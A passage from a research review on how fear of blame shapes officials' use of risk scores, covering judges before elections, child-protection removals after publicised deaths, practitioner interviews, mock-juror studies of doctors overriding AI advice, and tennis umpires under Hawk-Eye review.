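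### Before an election and after a violent arrest

Elections change a judge's exposure to blame without changing the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

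This is unusually direct evidence that public scrutiny affects how officials use a risk score. Judges' sincere views about the harm of a miss should not strengthen just before an election and then fade. Their response also fits the prediction that blame makes it especially risky to lower a high score. However, the judges may have been trying to win votes by looking tough rather than to avoid being attacked as lenient. The finding also concerns judges who stopped overriding high scores, so it doesn't show that scrutiny makes officials raise low ones.

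In a 2023 paper, Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over a judge's next four shifts, her release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was largest in the second shift, and the rate was back to normal by the fourth.

The judge usually hadn't released the violent defendant herself, so nobody could blame her for the new crime. She may have imagined herself in a colleague's position, and Albright suggests that publicity about such crimes could make lenient decisions riskier for judges. But Angelova and colleagues think that judges overreacted to a vivid event. Release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among judges who predicted misconduct poorly and did not fall among those who predicted it well. The drop was larger for non-white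 defendants, at 10 points. Fear of blame doesn't obviously explain why skilled judges didn't become stricter, so overreaction seems more likely. A stronger test would follow judges after someone they had released themselves committed a serious crime.

### Randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared judges' decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge would see the assessment. The assessment contained a six-point score for missing court, another for new crime, a yes-or-no warning about violence, and an overall recommendation that the judge could ignore.

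The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Judges chose between a signature bond, which released the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail. Imai and colleagues found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on this choice. They found some signs that it made judges harsher towards men it rated as risky and more lenient towards women.

A small average effect doesn't rule out the possibility that low scores protect judges from blame for releasing people. High scores could expose judges to more blame for releases, and the two effects could cancel out. The trial could also have underestimated the effect of the scores because the same judges handled cases with and without them. A judge who had learned from the scores which defendants tended to be low risk could use that knowledge in cases without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision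 Makers In Mind* (2025) divided the trial's cases among simulated judges to examine how an experiment's design can change the estimated effect.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial to compare judges with the tool. The tool's recommendations did not make the judges' bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the judges to decide. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges elsewhere did worse than their tool, but they studied a different tool in different courts. They also adjusted the tool to release as many people as each judge did, whereas the Wisconsin study took the recommendations as they were. This matters because a tool can rank people well but still recommend cash bail too often.

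In a sister trial in four Utah counties, judges made their first release decision entirely from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the police statements and other documents the judges had seen. The paper uses these data to develop a different kind of risk tool, but researchers could also use them to check whether judges who rejected a low score had evidence of danger that the score had missed.

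### England after Baby P

Most studies of what agencies do after a publicised death involve no algorithm. They can show that blame, or the attention that comes with it, lowers the threshold at which officials intervene, but not that it makes officials override a score.

Peter Connelly, a toddler known in the press as Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in 2007. The case became national news on 11 November 2008, and the press fiercely criticised the council responsible for protecting him. Within weeks, councils across England asked family courts for many more care orders, which allow them to take children into care. The monthly figures below come from Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these courts, as reported by Family Law's *Care applications increase by 66%* (2009), The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* and other news outlets.

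| Month | Applications | Same month a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 693 | 417 | 66% |
| March 2009 | 739 | about 536 | 38% |
| June 2009 | 784 | 368 | 113% |
| July 2009 | 755 | 485 | 56% |

Cafcass later revised some of these counts slightly. The June figure led to headlines about applications doubling, but the comparison was with June 2008, an exceptionally quiet month. Nicholas Crichton, a London family judge quoted in Local Government Lawyer, said applications had dipped in 2008 after a new procedure required councils to do more preparation and the courts began charging them the full cost of proceedings. The rise of 66 per cent is a fairer measure because its baseline, December 2007, came before these changes.

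Some of the increase may have come from councils catching up on cases they had postponed. Referrals to children's services had also risen sharply, so councils might have made more applications even if their threshold had not changed. Gordon Carson of Community Care reported that the recession was possibly also causing more family breakdown, abuse and neglect.

Cafcass thought caution was part of the reason for the extra applications. According to The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar*, it said some social workers were referring "lower level concerns" because they feared making a mistake by under-reacting. This directly describes blame lowering a threshold, but doesn't show how many of the extra applications it explains.

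In 2012 Cafcass was still describing a "continuing unprecedented rise" in care applications. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* later reported a rate of 9.7 applications per 10,000 children, up from 5.9 in 2008–09. Cafcass attributed this to changes in thresholds or policy rather than to population growth. A backlog would have cleared by then, but the fear caused by a single scandal might also have faded. The government had also issued new child-protection guidance in 2009, and staff may have kept following stricter rules after the publicity ended.

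A more basic weakness of the English figures is that every council heard the news at the same time, which left no unaffected part of England for comparison. Researchers at the NFER, an education research foundation, counted applications from April 2007 to December 2009 and surveyed council directors.

### Publicised child deaths in the United States

American agencies are more useful for this purpose because a death can dominate the news in one state while getting little coverage in another. In *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, Heath (2023) searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and identified 60 periods of unusually heavy coverage of children who had died from abuse or neglect. Heath then compared each affected state or county with places that had not recently had such coverage.

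After a publicised death, the rate at which agencies removed young children from home for the first time rose by an average of 19 per cent over two years. The increase was still present at the end of that period.

Publicity seems to have mattered more than the death itself. About three children die from maltreatment every month in the average state, so an agency can learn little from one more death about how dangerous families are in general. Removals rose by 23 per cent when at least one story about a death appeared in the first five pages of a newspaper. When coverage was similarly heavy but appeared only on later pages, they rose by about 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. The amount of coverage also depended partly on luck. For example, no surge of coverage coincided with a local team playing in a major sports final. The deaths reported in the first five pages may still have been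 more shocking or involved worse mistakes by the agency.

Heath also tested whether agencies were receiving more reports. In the smaller set of places with data on this, reports from the public rose by only 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. The number of reports that agencies chose to investigate rose by about 4 per cent, and removals per investigated report rose by about 10 per cent. Most of the increase in removals therefore came from decisions inside the agencies.

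The increase in removals varied with children's predicted risk. Heath calculated a risk score for each investigated child, based on the chance of another investigation within six months. The agencies' staff never saw these scores. Removals rose by 30 per cent among the tenth of children with the highest scores and did not rise among the lowest four-tenths. A lower threshold for removal could explain this pattern as well as better targeting could. Only about 5 per cent of investigated reports lead to removal, so the children just below the old threshold would mostly have been in the top tenth too.

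Courts later ended parents' rights permanently in a smaller share of removals than before. This suggests that the additional children had been in somewhat less danger on average, which gives some support to the idea of a lower threshold for removal. Agencies also increased removals of Black children more than those of White children with similar risk scores, so risk alone does not explain which children they removed.

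Critics call these surges "foster care panics". Richard Wexler, who campaigns against unnecessary removals, told The Appeal that there is "absolutely no evidence" that they make children safer. Heath found no clear change in child deaths, but among children on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, hospital stays with injury diagnoses fell by about one for every six additional removals. Some of the added caution may therefore have prevented harm, although agencies changed other things at the same time.

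New York City's response to the killing of seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown in January 2006 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of fear. The city's child-protection agency had received two reports about her family and left her at home. The New York Post put her death on its front page for nine days in a row. Within a week the agency had disciplined six workers, suspending three without pay. Council members later called for its director to resign. Removals rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006 and stayed almost as high for five years.

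Any caseworker could see that she might be disciplined for missing a child in danger, as six people already had been. But the mayor also announced $16 million for staff and training, and the agency reviewed all its open cases and changed its rules for investigations. A caseworker who removed more children in 2006 may have been afraid of discipline, or she may finally have had time to investigate properly.

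## What practitioners say about blame

Researchers have asked officials in several countries about their motives, which removal figures can't show, and a few have listened to officials making decisions. Some officials talk openly about protecting themselves. Others explain their decisions by pointing to what the score leaves out and never mention blame.

### Defensible and defensive decisions

British probation staff usually call a decision "defensible" if the official could justify it to an inquiry even after it turned out badly, by showing that she collected the relevant information, used a sound method and recorded her reasons. The criminologist Hazel Kemshall promoted the idea in a 1998 article subtitled "Or it's the doers wot get the blame". A decision is defensive if the official makes it to protect herself, although she thinks another choice would be better.

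Suppose Daniel's officer telephones his former partner and learns that the threat was twelve years ago and that he has not contacted her since. The officer writes this down and leaves Daniel's rating at "low". Her decision is defensible even if Daniel later attacks someone. If she instead raises the rating to "high" because she fears being named in an inquiry, her decision is defensive. It is still easy to defend, because the file does contain a threat and nobody is likely to complain. Whether a decision is defensible depends on how the official reached it. This standard doesn't settle how much risk she should accept, so officials with thresholds of 1 per cent and 5 per cent could both meet it.

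In advice published by HM Inspectorate of Probation, Kemshall tells practitioners, "You owe it to yourself to make the most defensible decision you can." This appeals to the officer's own interest. An officer could take it as encouragement to be thorough, or as a warning to choose whatever nobody will question. In a later report on bias and error, Kemshall recognises the personal consequences for staff who get risk wrong, according to the criminal-justice blogger Russell Webster.

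Few researchers had looked closely at how criminal-justice practitioners reach their judgments. Kerry Baker pointed out that child-protection decisions had received more attention, and named Kemshall's (1998) work in probation as an exception. That work followed a crisis over crimes by people on probation, and used vignettes (short case descriptions) to examine the values and knowledge behind risk assessments.

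### How often managers admit to protecting themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one where the manager passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that protects himself or herself. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent of managers reported at least one. The average was 2.5, and 17 per cent said at least half of their decisions had been defensive.

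The sample was not random. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and senior ones had to forward the invitation to those below them. Artinger and colleagues estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 people. They think the survey's figures are too low, because managers who expected embarrassing answers from subordinates had a reason not to forward it. But people with a grievance about office politics may have been keener to reply, which would make the figures too high.

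Managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams responded to mistakes by looking for someone to blame. The correlation was modest, at 0.31, so differences in how teams treated failure accounted for about a tenth of the variation in reported defensive decisions. Some of the correlation may also be due to managers who were unhappy at work and gave negative answers to both sets of questions.

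The managers' examples have little to do with misses. Of the 298 relevant ones, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19 per cent were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a disruptive senior employee to avoid a confrontation, and some services stalled for 16 months. The survey shows that self-protection is common in public offices and that people will admit to it anonymously. It is weaker evidence about officials who face an inquiry after a death, and these managers were not using risk scores.

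### Raising and lowering ratings in northern England

*In defence of actuarialism* comes closer to the question of overrides. It draws on interviews with 29 probation officers, mental-health social workers and forensic social workers in northern England. Some used actuarial tools, which calculate risk from statistics about similar people. The fieldwork ended in 2011, less than three years after the press attacks over Baby P.

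Probation officers spoke openly about the danger of lowering a score. One imagined a man with a 70 per cent likelihood of reoffending and said it would be hard to justify predicting that he would be all right, because someone might later ask "why did you over rule the score?" Another said that an officer who downgrades a person's risk is "taking a risk doing it". Both statements match the earlier calculation, in which officials face the most blame when they lower a high score and the predicted harm then occurs.

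Another probation officer described a man with a fairly low score on OGRS, a statistical tool that predicts reconviction. The officer considered him a low risk of harm but had a worrying feeling about him and raised him to high risk. The man eventually went back to prison. The article attributes the officer's decision to fear of blame, but the officer's words ("what if…") could equally express concern for a possible victim. English probation staff also judge the risk of serious harm separately from OGRS, so the officer may have raised that judgment rather than overridden the OGRS score.

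A mental-health social worker gave both self-protection and sincere belief as reasons, saying that "its your job on the line" and then that some people are plainly risky whatever the tool indicates. Researchers can't tell how much each reason contributes to a decision like this, and the worker may not be able to either.

Practitioners also described their fears in the interviews. One mental-health social worker imagined being on the front page of the Daily Mail, with journalists at the door and the worker's children being harassed, and doubted that managers would offer any protection. The worker knew this was unlikely, but even a remote chance of it could change a decision. A probation officer was terrified of returning to the office after a few days away, and admitted worrying more about the personal consequences than about the people under supervision.

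Practitioners did not worry nearly as much about unneeded interventions. A forensic social worker said that when a patient stays confined and nothing happens, staff can't tell whether they were right, "so it's pretty academic really". Dershowitz made almost the same point about psychiatrists in 1969. A mental-health social worker said that tribunals were meant to check for too much caution, but that managers did not press staff about it day to day.

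Other practitioners defended caution on its merits. One argued that services should learn from past failures and take fewer chances, even if clients were worse off as a result. Several also took risks on purpose. One mental-health social worker said there would be no point in discharging patients if staff reacted to every small setback. The article doesn't report how many of the 29 held each view, so it shows that some practitioners fear blame but not how common the fear is.

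### What child-protection staff think the score leaves out

Interviews depend on memory and on what people choose to reveal. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* by using word-for-word transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 reports.

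The county had recently introduced a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The tool applies a form of regression to 460 pieces of information from official records to predict whether the child will be removed from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss a report first, then look at the score and consider it in their final decision.

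When a score agreed with their view, caseworkers noted this and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "very neutral" and didn't know what to make of it. The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children removed at each score, but nobody discussed those percentages or used them to set a threshold.

Caseworkers had the most to say when an extreme score contradicted their judgment, and they usually attributed the disagreement to a fault in the tool. They thought it relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, and lacked context, such as whether a parent was already seeing a counsellor. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns on record were old and the agency had already looked into them.

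Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise because they had so few reports. By a rough calculation from their figures, the odds of being investigated could still have been three times as high for a child with the top score as for a child with the bottom score.

Blame is not among the concerns that Eiermann and colleagues report. The closest is one team's worry that a supervisor might reverse their decision not to investigate "because of the score". A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, both times towards more intervention. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to press colleagues to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a caseworker saw a score of 20 and felt uncomfortable about taking no further action on an allegation of sexual abuse.

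Eiermann and colleagues connect these two cases with a slight rise in investigations of high-scoring children in the wider trial, and suggest that staff may have been worried about misses. Staff could also have been responding to the information in the score. Children with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance of removal within two years, compared with less than 5 per cent for those scoring below 9, which is a good reason to look at a report again.

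Caseworkers did not mention blame, but that is only weak evidence that they did not fear it. They knew researchers were recording them, and few people would tell a room of colleagues that they were voting to investigate to keep their jobs. They also decided as a group, which may have left each of them with less to fear. Still, a team driven by fear would have found it hard not to investigate a family with a score of 19.

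Call screeners in Allegheny County gave similar reasons for disagreeing with their tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. Screeners attributed some high scores to separated parents repeatedly reporting each other, or to a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also disagreed with low scores, and in one such case chose to investigate because of worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child.

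Some of these workers objected that the tool predicted removal over two years, when they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One pointed out that an investigation could make removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child. A worker who rejects a score on these grounds may still accept that it is accurate.

Dislike of algorithms seems to explain little. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment that gave child-protection workers access to a score for randomly chosen families, likewise found no sign of aversion in what workers told the researchers. Their discussions shifted towards matters the tool didn't cover. Lack of time may be a larger obstacle. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of another American child-welfare agency, 16 interviewees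 (80 per cent) said constraints such as high caseloads kept them from using its tools as intended.

### Pressure to agree with the tool

The blame that Allegheny's staff talked about was mainly for rejecting the tool's advice. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the scores that normally require an investigation. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had overridden too often in certain months. One described helping a screener decide whether to accept a high score for a minor allegation, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

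Some staff therefore accepted high scores against their own judgment. This supports McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that a mistake is worse for an official who has gone against a recommendation. In Allegheny, an official could expect criticism just for disagreeing too often, even without making a mistake. Because the meetings dealt with overrides of the highest scores, the pressure led to more investigations. This caution would not appear in a record of overrides, because the official had accepted the score.

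Staff also had reason to agree with the highest scores because rejecting one meant writing an explanation, which they found tedious and thought nobody would use.

Caseworkers, by contrast, pressed for fewer investigations. They had to carry them out and sometimes complained to supervisors about unnecessary ones. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor decline to investigate a report with a score of 13, partly to spare caseworkers the work. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool.

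Although the score came mostly from official records, screeners could also influence it by choosing the category of allegation and which people to list on the report. One worker avoided overdoing the allegations if they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. The probation officer who marks doubtful items as present does the opposite, aiming for a higher rating.

British police have said less about blame in published interviews. *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (Babuta and Oswald, 2019), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, draws on two roundtables and interviews with 13 representatives of law-enforcement agencies and five academic and legal experts. One police interviewee said that officers "often disagree with the algorithm" and welcomed the disagreement. A second warned that professional judgment might be another word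 for bias, and a third that a risk score could influence an officer's thinking.

None of these remarks shows whether officers who disagree with a tool raise or lower its predictions, or whether they fear the consequences. The project was about bias, so the interviewers had little reason to ask. Its police interviewees spoke for their agencies, and a person who oversees a tool may be more relaxed about disagreement than the officer who would be held responsible for failing to identify a dangerous person. The civil-liberties campaign group Liberty has argued that officers will hesitate to overrule an algorithm because they could be held to account if someone then commits a serious crime, according to Beautridge (2019), but this is a prediction rather than something officers reported.

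### How far to trust these accounts

| Study | Whom the researchers studied | Blame | Other reasons people gave or showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artinger and colleagues | 950 German public managers, by survey | Fear mentioned mainly in colleagues | Avoiding conflict, pressure from superiors |
| *In defence of actuarialism* | 29 English practitioners, by interview | Fear of blame for misses | Worry about harm, lessons from past failures |
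| Eiermann and colleagues | Colorado teams discussing 207 reports, by recording | Not reported | Too much weight on history, missing context |
| Kawakami and colleagues | 13 Allegheny staff, by interview and observation | Fear of criticism for rejecting high scores | Missing context, wrong time span, workload |
| Babuta and Oswald | 13 police representatives and 5 experts, by interview | Not reported | Professional judgment, bias |

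People don't always know or admit what influences them. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues in an interview that the score had never changed his or her recommendation. During the observations, the same screener switched to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to require an investigation. The interview alone would have suggested that the tool had no effect.

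Fear may be particularly hard to admit. In the German survey, 11 per cent of managers said people make defensive decisions out of fear, but they mostly meant their colleagues. None of the examples they gave from their own experience involved someone who was overly afraid. They may have been hiding their own fear or guessing wrongly about other people's.

People can also exaggerate outside pressure to excuse their own choices. The German managers cited politics in 14 per cent of their explanations for defensive decisions but in only 9 per cent of their examples. Local politicians directly influenced some managers' work, but those managers reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. Artinger and colleagues suggest that some managers used politics as a scapegoat. An English social worker who blames the Daily Mail for a cautious decision might also be covering for another reason, such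 as dislike of the client.

Interviews can also overstate fear of blame. A caseworker who lies awake over a child she left at home may describe a cautious decision as covering herself because her colleagues talk that way, even though she is mostly afraid for the child. An interviewer would record fear of blame, although the caseworker would have made the same decision if nobody could ever trace it to her.

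Complaints about missing context are easier to believe because a researcher can often confirm, for example, that a father was in jail or a parent was seeing a counsellor. But they don't explain why overrides in probation go almost entirely upwards. In Colorado and Allegheny, staff often used facts the tool lacked to justify leaving high-scoring families alone. The English probation officers mentioned blame when explaining why they hesitated to lower a score, so their interviews are better evidence about why downratings are rare than about why officers raise the ratings of people like Daniel.

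## Experiments that vary who is blamed

The English probation officers who hesitated to lower a score expected others to blame them if the person reoffended. Experimenters can test whether that expectation is realistic by giving volunteers the same story with one detail changed, such as how the case ended or what a computer advised, and comparing how harshly they judge the decision. Other researchers have studied whether people decide differently when they expect such judgments. Most of this work concerns medicine, laboratory tasks and sport, since no agency would randomly assign staff to face blame while they handled real cases.

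### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate a list of medical decisions. In one story, a man of 55 had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Each student rated this decision twice, at widely separated points in the list, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

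The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so the death was no evidence of how well he had decided. Marking him down because of it was outcome bias. Across seven pairs of stories, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

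Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery story with 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original, although the two designs measure it somewhat differently. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower when the patient died. An inquiry is more like this version, because its members see only the ending that happened.

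Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as evidence that there were warning signs. They also distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how likely it looked beforehand. Their students had the probabilities in front of them, so hindsight bias could not explain the result. Both biases could affect a real inquiry. Suppose Daniel's officer puts his risk at 3 per cent, leaves him at "low", and he attacks someone. Investigators may conclude that the risk must have looked more like 30 per cent. Whichever figure they accept, they may also judge her decision more harshly than they would have if nothing had happened.

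Outcome bias counts against whichever decision ends badly. In the story, the students thought worse of the physician's choice to operate when the patient died. The bias favours caution in probation and child protection because a miss has a visible bad ending and an unneeded intervention usually doesn't. If an officer rates everyone on her caseload high, almost all of her cases will end without serious violence, and people who judge by results will think she decided well.

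### Doctors who reject a computer's advice

Medical experiments resemble overrides more closely because they vary whether the decision-maker followed a machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to act as potential jurors. Each volunteer read one version of a story in which a doctor consulted an approved AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the usual dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the woman in every version. The volunteers rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

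In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) later ran the same experiment with 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of lay juries. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

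| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Accepted its advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual | Rejected its advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Accepted its advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected its advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, the doctor lost 1.2 points for going against the machine, whichever dose the patient received, but only 0.7 points for giving an unusual dose. McLaughlin and Spiess assumed in their model that a mistake is worse for someone who has rejected a recommendation, and these volunteers judged the doctor that way.

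The penalty was much smaller in the later samples. Among the American public it fell to 0.4 points, perhaps because people had become more familiar with AI and its mistakes by 2023. The German gaps were in the same direction, but two of the four could easily be due to chance.

Neither dose was the cautious choice, so these results show a penalty for disagreement rather than for leniency. Every doctor in the stories had AI advice, so the ratings can't show whether accepting it gives more protection than having none. The volunteers also read a short text and heard no expert witnesses, and Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of theirs for failing comprehension questions.

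### Overruling a warning and overruling a reassurance

Radiologists, like probation officers, can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on radiologists' liability, led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 participants. They considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Bernstein said that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

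A doctor who misses a problem despite a recorded AI warning can therefore be blamed more than a doctor who misses it without any AI. The earlier calculations rest on the same assumption about an official who lowers a high score.

Overruling a reassuring result is safer for a radiologist than overruling a warning, because a needless scan leaves no missed disease to bring before a jury. Malpractice experiments start with a patient who has been harmed, so they mostly measure the blame for overruling a warning and are weaker evidence about officials who raise a low score.

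Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, in which the university's researchers gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case and varied how the radiologist had used the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of the jurors found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice.

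Real courts have had little chance to confirm any of this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites a report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review adds that a doctor could be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. Many malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although the expected verdict influences the settlement. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability probably also influences the hospitals that choose AI tools and the developers who make them. Either group could respond by setting the tools to give more warnings.

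### Judges who reject an algorithm's advice

People may not judge public officials the way they judge doctors. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran two survey experiments about judges who receive advice from an algorithm, using three representative samples of Americans. They tested the concern that people would punish a judge for departing from the advice, which would push judges to rely on it too much. They found no support for the pattern of blame they had expected.

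For bail and probation, this result deserves more weight than the medical ones because its setting is much closer. The results may differ because a malpractice juror has to decide whether other doctors would have done the same, and approved software is some evidence that they would have. The public, by contrast, may expect judges to make up their own minds.

But officials say they fear blame from people other than survey respondents. A probation officer worries about her manager, an inquiry panel and the newspapers, who may all react differently from a member of the public reading a paragraph about a stranger. The Allegheny call screeners felt pressure from an analytics team that counted overrides, not from voters. So officials may be blamed inside their agency for overruling a machine even if the public doesn't blame them.

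### Judged on results or on method

Harsh observers can change decisions only if officials anticipate them. Psychologists have studied this anticipation as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to somebody else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse, and found that all three can happen. Tetlock later told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

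The effect of accountability depends largely on what people have to justify. Under outcome accountability, the manager of Daniel's officer would ask after a year whether anyone on the officer's caseload had committed a serious crime. Under process accountability, the manager would ask what the officer had read, whom she had phoned and how she had weighed the evidence, and would pay little attention to what happened afterwards.

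In most laboratory studies, people make better judgements when they answer for their method (process accountability) than when they answer for results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities more accurately, and made them less likely to persist with a failing plan just because they had already invested in it. One proposed reason is that the stress of answering for results they cannot fully control may make people think more rigidly, whereas people who answer for their method know they will be safe if they use a sound one.

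In a 1986 experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people an explicit rule for a task in which chance played a part. Those who had to answer for the accuracy of their judgments were less likely to use the rule, because they looked for something better. Patil and colleagues treat this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But it may also lead an official to abandon a sound risk formula because she can't accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Pressure for results could therefore increase overrides without making them more cautious.

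Patil and colleagues criticize this research because, in most of the process experiments, people didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred. They therefore looked for the most widely defensible approach, which encouraged balanced thinking. Staff in a real agency usually know what their managers want and may just do that. If a probation office habitually raises the risk score in doubtful cases, an officer who has to justify her method can say that she followed the office's practice.

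The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process or outcomes. People accountable for their method usually expected an interview about their thinking, which could suggest that the researchers respected them. People accountable for results sometimes expected only a bonus for good answers. Small differences in wording can matter too, such as whether researchers ask people to explain a conclusion or tell them they will have to.

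The outcome experiments also leave a gap in explaining why officials raise risk scores. Evaluators in these experiments often compared participants' answers with a statistical model or an expert's opinion, so an error in either direction would presumably have counted against participants. Officials who fear blame for misses face more blame for underestimating harm than for overestimating it.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

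Professional tennis offers a test because a rule change suddenly made one kind of mistake more troublesome than the other. From March 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates where the ball landed to within a few millimetres. Officials still made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenged, a large screen showed the crowd where the ball had landed, and a wrong call was corrected immediately.

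When a tennis official calls a ball "in" that was out, the mistake is easy to correct, because reversing the call usually settles who won the point. Calling a ball "out" that was in is harder to correct, because the call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision as well.

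In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's matches without review with 589 in which players could challenge calls. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at tournaments that did not yet allow challenges, so the researchers could check the calls in both groups against the same measurements. The table shows officials' mistakes, before any correction, on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

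| Mistake, per 100 calls | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 |

After adjusting for differences between the matches, the total fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Officials showed no sign of taking less care in the expectation that the machine would catch their errors.

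The mix of mistakes changed most on the closest calls. Without review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line, and with review this rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. Among balls less than 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. As the threshold formula predicts, officials seem to have wanted stronger evidence before calling a ball "out", the call that had become worse to get wrong. This shift raised the overall error rate on serves, the fastest shots, by about 7 points when the ball landed within 20 mm of the line.

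Players' challenges corrected 34 per cent of the wrong "in" calls but only 22 per cent of the wrong "out" calls, so an official who wanted as few public corrections as possible would have had a reason to call doubtful balls out. Officials instead shifted toward calling them in, which suggests that they cared more about how unpleasant a reversal would be than about how likely it was.

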